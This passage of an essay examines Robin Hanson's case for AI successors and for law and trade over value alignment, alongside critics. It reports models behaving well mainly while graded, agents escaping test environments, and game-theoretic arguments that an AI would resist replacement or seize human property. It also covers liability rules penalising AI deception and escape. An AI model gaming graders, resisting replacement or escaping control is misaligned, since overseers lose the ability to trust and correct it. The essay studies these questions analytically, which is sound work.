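These models had not had the safety training that companies give to released models, and the tests covered only coding, where it is often obvious what will be graded. Hanson, who co-wrote *The Elephant in the Brain*, a book about the selfish motives that people hide from themselves, could also reply that working for approval is very human. But most people who flatter the boss also love their families, and seeking a high score does not show that an AI cares about anything of that kind. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model's good behaviour may not last when no grader is present or the grader no longer has power over it. The experiment therefore supports Carlsmith's objection. Training for useful work can teach an AI to behave as we want while we are checking, without making it share our values.

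### Would it be acceptable for AIs to replace us?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks would object to AIs replacing us even if they inherited most of our culture. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns about utilitarians at AI companies, people who want as much well-being as possible no matter who has it. He says they imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

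Hanson is similarly tolerant of AIs replacing humans, but his reasons differ from a utilitarian's. He asks what will carry on from us, whereas a utilitarian asks how well things will go for whoever exists. A blissful AI with no trace of human culture would satisfy the utilitarian but be a poor descendant by Hanson's standards. An AI that kept our laws and music but felt nothing would satisfy neither a utilitarian nor most parents. Hendrycks opposes the idea, present in both views, that humans have no special claim to the future.

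Hanson's main argument against such a claim is that moral philosophers distrust intuitions that favour one's own group. He admits that he may feel less horror at strange minds than most people do because he is on the autistic spectrum, though he doesn't think this makes him wrong. But he also relies on partiality when he asks us to indulge AIs because they are our descendants. So he needs a reason why partiality should depend on cultural descent and not on anything else that people love about one another. Evolution isn't such a reason, because it explains why we have our attachments but not which ones we should keep.

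Descent is also less clear for AIs than for people. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) notes that our concepts of survival and self-interest were made for single, continuous lives and break down for an AI that can be copied, paused, branched or merged. Hanson's theory avoids this problem by counting later versions of a thing as its descendants, but then an AI that lasts forever and one that makes way for its offspring both continue a lineage.

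Hendrycks has also used Hanson's Darwinian framework to reach the opposite conclusion. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine*, he argued that natural selection among AIs would give them drives to preserve themselves, dominate and gather resources. If he is right, the competition that makes AIs successful descendants would also make them dangerous to live with.

### Descendants Hanson would regret

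Hanson's later warnings about cultural drift raise the question of how much change he accepts. He defined the term in *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, a 2024 episode of The Jim Rutt Show. Some changes follow a programme that selection favoured long ago, as when animals change with the seasons, and others result from selection among competing variants. He calls all other change drift, and says there is no particular reason to think it is adaptive, meaning good for a culture's survival and spread. He also said that rapid change in our most fundamental values should scare us.

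Hanson gave a fuller account in a later interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. In 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them living close to starvation and trying hard not to change. A village with harmful marriage customs soon lost out to its neighbours. Since then nations have merged these cultures, and elites everywhere have become much alike. Wealth and peace keep failing cultures alive, while youth movements deliberately change norms without asking whether the new ones will help society last. Hanson sees falling fertility as the clearest symptom of cultural drift, and he expects it to shrink the population and eventually halt innovation. Tyler disputes the word "drift" because in biology it implies an absence of selection, and he thinks selection is strongly favouring memes that reduce fertility.

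Hanson expects small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), to take over, as Christians did in the Roman Empire. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double every 20 years. At that rate they would need nearly three centuries to match today's world population of about eight billion. Hanson considers both groups good and reliable people, but they do not value open intellectual inquiry, which he values most in our culture. They are human successors who pass his test of adaptiveness, yet he would regret their victory. He could class them as existing rivals, towards whom his theory allows some wariness, but his regret is about their values.

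The interviewer asked why someone who welcomes AI descendants should suddenly care so much about this. Hanson replied that his first priority is to avoid extinction, so that something continues from us. After that, he thinks it makes sense for people to choose the few things they care about most and combine them with whatever will help them survive. He said that people should likewise ask which AI future they would prefer and push for it. He thinks it is unrealistic to demand that there be no AIs or that nothing change. This position allows for a modest kind of alignment and is closer to his critics' views than the 2023 essay suggests.

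Hanson remains as tolerant of change in AIs as he was before. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he writes that we should "still" let digital minds change their values about as much as humans would have changed theirs without digital minds, even if the digital minds change much faster. Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* also presents him as arguing both that AIs are our descendants and that cultural evolution may be humanity's biggest existential challenge. He still judges a lineage by whether it can adapt and continue, but he now thinks human culture is failing that standard.

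His attitude to control has changed more since 2012, when he wrote of "value totalitarianism". In *The End Of Culture*, he says the most promising remedies for drift would replace accidental cultural change with "deliberate steering". He would steer towards survival and does not want to preserve today's values as a whole. Someone would still be shaping what later generations of humans care about, and he admits in the interview that many people would resent being pushed.

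Hanson thinks AIs might escape the problem of cultural drift. They would get their norms from culture, as we do, so their norms could drift too. But AIs are cheap to copy, so their numbers would grow until their wages fell to subsistence, and selection among them would be strong again. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes capitalism will select among AI cultures in this way, as long as people don't shield AIs from markets out of love or tie them to human culture out of fear. He argues that if AI culture has to follow ours, it will decline too.

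According to the title of Hanson's interview with The Trajectory, a successor must be adaptive. His regret about the Amish shows that adaptiveness is not enough to make a successor welcome, even to him. A reader of his post on capitalism and AI raised the more serious problem that the obvious adaptation for an AI culture would be to cut humans out. Adaptiveness gives no reason to object to that, and Hanson relies on law and competition to prevent it.

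## The preference for law and trade over control of values

In October 2009, Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid and easily killed. At a workshop that week, two dozen specialists were happy to accept powerful robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. In "Prefer Law To Values", Hanson explained why he thought both groups had missed the main point.

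Suppose you had to move to another country. You would want to live near people you already like, in a place where your skills earn good money, goods are cheap and nobody is likely to rob or kill you. You would not look for a place full of stupid or sickly people, and you would hardly consult the World Values Survey, which records what people in different countries say they believe. Hanson applies the same test to immigrants. Whether they can do useful work and will obey the law matters far more than their values. Their values still matter a little, since you may dislike newcomers who crowd your hiking trails and welcome those whose taste in food brings better shops.

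While robots are roughly our equals, Hanson wants them to be capable and law-abiding, because such robots make the best partners. Once they far surpass us, he thinks we will be more like people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who will respect their savings. If robots use the same law to keep the peace with us as they use among themselves, Hanson expects our "retirement income" to buy a comfortable, though not central, place in their world.

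Hanson relies on robots having their own reasons to want secure property. If the same rules protect your house and a robot's factory, a robot that takes the house weakens the factory's protection. In his April 2023 Quillette essay, Hanson points out that working adults could kill all the retirees and take their wealth. He says economists think legal punishment and social disapproval do more than altruism to keep such things rare. Anyone who starts one seizure should also fear becoming the target of the next.

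However, the comparison with retirees makes his case look stronger than it is. Most workers have parents who are retired or soon will be, and they expect to retire themselves, whereas AIs have no prospect of becoming human.

A reader of the 2009 post asked why, if we can build robots that value obeying the law, we would not give them other good values too. Hanson's approach requires less of the designer, because an AI need not care about the law for its own sake if it wants something that a court could take away. But the approach works only if somebody is strong enough to enforce the court's decision.

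### An AI that wants you to do well

Katja Grace replied in 2009 that an AI could share your values without caring about you. You and your neighbour may both value comfort, but each care only about your own. The people Hanson was criticizing wanted an AI that cares about your comfort. Grace wrote that this would, in principle, be far better than trading with the AI. She compared what people gain from trading with the world economy to what they would gain if its most heartfelt wish were to please them.

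Even so, she expected law to get more attention in practice, and thought it should. It is hard to tell what a mind smarter than yours wants, because you cannot predict what it would do if it wanted something else. People have the same trouble with large organizations. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but could never find out whether its break policy is the best possible by everyone's values. And only an AI's makers choose its values, so everyone else has to trust them, but outsiders can check whether the AI follows simple rules.

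Grace made an exception for an AI so powerful that only its programmer has any say, a case where values may matter most. The tests on OpenAI's o3 suggest a further limit, because a rule that outsiders enforce by checking may hold only while they can check. The late version kept its promise mainly when it believed honesty would score well.

### Three reasons to fear strangers

Hanson returned to the subject in 2010 with *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had warned that we could not expect to survive in the long run if a superior AI system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence. Hanson called this "an unhealthy obsession with foreigner values" and said that Chalmers had given no reason to fear robots beyond the usual reasons to fear foreigners.

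The oldest of the three he names is fear of strangers, which our ancestors evolved because their ways of keeping the peace worked only among people they knew. Trade, contracts, law and treaties now work between people who look, talk and act differently. The parties need to understand each other's language and know what behaviour to expect, but they don't need to want the same things.

People may also fear that richer strangers will outbid them for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. Similar values make this more likely, because strangers who prefer mountains would not bid for those houses.

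Hanson accepts that war and theft are a real danger, but he says large societies have reduced both by making commitments and monitoring important acts, with little help from empathy. The mere possibility that a foreign country will attack one day would hardly justify exterminating its people now.

Some readers took Hanson to mean that robots' values don't matter, so he added a note. It says that they do matter, but that worrying about them distracts people from better ways to live in peace. He recommends that humans and robots live among each other, so that many natural alliances include both. He also wants them to share institutions that treat both as similarly as possible.

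Differing values affect the risk of theft, though Hanson treats them as relevant mainly to the fear of strangers. A neighbour who cares whether you starve needs less deterrence than one who is indifferent. Chalmers's neutral AI would take your land as soon as it stood to gain more than it would lose by doing so.

### Richer, with less to eat

People can also lose what they need without any theft. Suppose humans receive 10% of a total income of 1,000, and a plot of the land that feeds them costs 1. AI then multiplies total income by a hundred, the human share falls to 1%, and land becomes twenty times as expensive. Human income rises from 100 to 1,000, but it now buys only 50 plots instead of 100.

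| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Human share | 10% | 1% |
| Human income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Price of a plot | 1 | 20 |
| Plots humans can afford | 100 | 50 |

Humans are ten times richer but can afford only half as much land, because its price has risen twentyfold. They can buy more of anything whose price has risen less than tenfold, which probably includes most manufactured goods and nearly all software.

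Hanson's 2023 essay gives several reasons why the human share might fall. AIs may be more patient savers than people, more productive, or better protected from theft. AIs that manage business for distant human owners may also keep some of the proceeds, as human managers do when nobody can follow exactly what they are doing.

In a grimmer precedent from his 2010 post, Hanson imagines people a century ago who loved working with horses and could foresee the car. They could reasonably expect their relative wages to fall, but he adds in brackets that the horses did far worse, since "most could not afford subsistence wages".

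Horses had only their labour to sell, but Hanson argues that humans' modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights are secure in the future. In the illustration, a family that already owned its plot could keep eating from it whatever the price. But Hanson says that almost everyone today owns neither AIs nor the things AIs need, such as hardware, energy, patents and land. Most people are therefore closer to the horses' position than he allows, unless they acquire such assets before their wages collapse.

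### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence even if no AI plotted against them. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot run without people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century. States need workers to tax and soldiers to fight for them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

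Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence over where the economy goes. Hanson accepts that this may happen and doesn't object if AIs earn their position under the rules we now apply to one another. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

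This is a harder problem for Hanson than a robot revolt because it can happen lawfully. Law defines who owns what, but legislatures can change the law, and wealth influences them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, gave an example in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. A family lives contentedly on an acre of land in a vast machine economy. Others come to see this as "criminally decadent", since the same acre and sunlight could support perhaps millions of simulated beings who seem more deserving. Duvenaud also mentioned the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

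The aristocrats are a better precedent for Hanson than for Duvenaud. By Duvenaud's own account, they ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, which is roughly the retirement Hanson promises humans. Duvenaud admitted that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not go on collecting a small rent forever, and that keeping them alive might be very cheap. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios also assume technology keeps advancing while people lose power. Mass unemployment could provoke enough resistance to interrupt that advance.

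Hanson doesn't claim certainty either, having called the safety of older people's property "far from assured" even without foom.

### Will the strong obey?

Carlsmith objects that Hanson too readily assumes the law will still protect humans from murder and violent overthrow once AIs have most of the hard power. Courts can restrain people because police and armies enforce their rulings. If AIs run the police and armies, laws protecting humans will be enforced only if the AIs choose to enforce them. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes incidents in 2026 in which unreleased AI agents escaped company test environments and attacked outside systems. These incidents show that AIs can be highly capable without being reliably law-abiding.

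Hanson replies that AIs would restrain one another. Liron Shapira pressed him on this on the podcast Doom Debates in July 2024, as Shapira recounts in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. Shapira described an AI clever enough to manipulate everybody on the internet at once. Hanson answered that this might work if there were only one such AI, but there would be billions at similar levels. He compared them to corporations, which are far better than any customer at designing products and advertisements. People survive among corporations, he argued, because corporations compete. Shapira replied that corporations are only mildly superhuman and still depend on human staff.

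This reply fails in the foom scenario, so there Hanson has to rely on his doubts about foom. One doubt, in a passage quoted in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, is that the runaway system would have to be extremely good at managing its own "now-enormous internal coordination problems". A mind the size of an economy might need something like law inside itself. But copies of one AI could share goals more fully than employees of one firm ever do, which would make coordination much easier.

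If there are many AIs, they need not form one coalition. Their interests may divide them by the firm or country they work for, with humans on every side. This makes a war of all AIs against all humans unlikely, but it does not make humans safe. Rivalry among powerful groups protects weaker ones when some of the powerful groups gain by defending them, but European empires fought one another for centuries while each took land from weaker peoples.

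Shapira put a similar case to Hanson, asking about his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson agreed that people have to look out for "sudden changes in law". He said this mattered less to someone visiting for a week than to someone retiring there, who would need a longer-term estimate of how well the rule of law would hold. Shapira later wrote that he had not made his question clear enough. He had meant Poland to stand for the whole world, with nowhere else to go.

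When asked whether he really expected AIs to accept human money and respect human property, Hanson said "one of the biggest risks" is that people may think of AIs as a separate category and so build separate legal, financial and political systems for them. AIs that later became more powerful than us would then have less to lose by disrupting our systems. He wants "shared mixed up systems" instead, which he called the best general strategy in history for limiting harm between groups.

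Relying on shared law and trade may be the best strategy available, but it has failed badly before. German Jews had been equal citizens for more than sixty years when the Nazis took power, sharing courts, businesses and often families with other Germans. The Nazis separated them by law within a few years, while most other Germans kept their property rights throughout. A government can rewrite a law that protects everybody to exclude one group if that group is easy to identify, and humans would be very easy to tell from AIs.

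### Legal rights for AIs

Hanson's advice to share institutions with AIs implies that AIs should have rights under them. In the 2023 essay he opposes enslaving any AI that might resent it. He expects AI wages to fall to subsistence, so owning an AI would earn little more than hiring a free one. Freeing AIs would cost humans little and remove a motive for revolt. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI company, likewise expects AIs with values unlike ours to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property. He compares them to genetically engineered humans, who might surpass the rest of us without trying to overthrow the government.

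*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) develops a similar idea with game theory. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The first AI has reason to resist, because it could achieve none of its goals once replaced. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, even though both would be better off at peace.

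They argue that a right not to be switched off would not prevent conflict between humans and AIs, because humans could not credibly promise to honour that right as AIs grew stronger. A treaty in which each side agrees not to destroy the other would also fail, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. They propose instead that AIs be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. Humans and AIs could then make many small bargains, such as trading computing power for a cancer drug, and each side would lose future bargains if it attacked.

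As a simplified example, suppose an AI gains 1 unit a year from trading with humans and values each year's gain at 95% of the previous year's. All its future trade is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 20 units. If seizing everything humans own would bring it 15 units after the costs of fighting, it does better to trade. But if human work loses most of its value and trade brings only 0.1 units a year, all its future trade is worth 2 units, and it does better to seize.

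Salib and Goldstein accept that private law rights will generate no safety if humans have nothing left to offer. They hope comparative advantage will postpone that day, perhaps indefinitely. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to prepare her tax return, even though she could do it herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers. But if it is short of energy, which people also use, it would do better to let them "starve in the dark".

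Comparative advantage ensures that workers have something worth selling, but not that they will earn enough to buy food, which is roughly what went wrong for the horses. Salib and Goldstein's argument protects humans only while their labour has value. Hanson's retirees have no labour to sell, so his argument needs AIs to respect their property purely because the AIs want the same law for themselves.

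Salib and Goldstein also offer some historical evidence on that point, quoting the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. When a merchant was imprisoned, foreigners could not recover what they had lent him, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. As Hanson would predict, an attack on one group's property damaged everybody's trade. The Inquisition continued the seizures anyway, because it kept the proceeds and others bore most of the cost.

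### Policies Hanson supports

Hanson would apply law to the makers of AI as well as to AIs. In *Foom Liability*, he proposes a rule meant to do little harm if foom is as unlikely as he thinks and much good if it isn't. He reasons that for every runaway AI that could kill everybody, there would be many near misses in which an AI tried and failed to deceive or escape its owners. Heavy penalties for near misses would give companies a reason to prevent the worst case too.

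Liability would be strict, as it is for keeping a tiger or using dynamite, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. The damages owed would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm done, M is a fixed amount above zero, F is a multiplier greater than 1, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from others. With M at $10 million and F at 2, an AI that did $5 million of harm would cost its owner $15 million if none of the signs contributed, $240 million if four did and $3.84 billion if all eight did. Owners would have to carry insurance to show that they could pay.

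Yudkowsky said he could see this "actually helping" if it were enforced worldwide. An outside assessment, also titled *Foom Liability*, prefers the rule to a pause or ban and suggests that the most ambitious laboratories insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The rule depends on a near miss coming before any catastrophe, because nobody could collect damages after one. It would also use law to encourage much of what Hanson's opponents call alignment, since companies would have a strong financial reason to watch their AIs' values if a large change in those values multiplied the damages they owed.

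His other main proposal addresses lost wages. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he defines an event, such as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. A fund then splits a global portfolio of shares, bonds and property into two claims. One pays out only if the event happens by a set date, and the other only if it does not. Workers buy the first, and investors who doubt the event will happen buy the second. If the first claim on $100 of assets sells for $5, a worker who spends $500 will own $10,000 of assets if the event happens by that date. The price also serves as a public forecast of the risk, as prices do in the prediction markets Hanson worked on earlier.

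He prefers this to a basic income paid from local taxes because the AI economy may concentrate in a few places, leaving other governments with little to tax. He estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. At that price, the fair payout is a single year's wages. It could support someone for life only if investments grew extremely fast afterwards, which Hanson expects in an AI economy. Under his sample definition, workers would get nothing if the same jobs disappeared over thirty years. Like the savings in his 2009 post, the claims are worth something only if whoever runs the economy by then still honours them.
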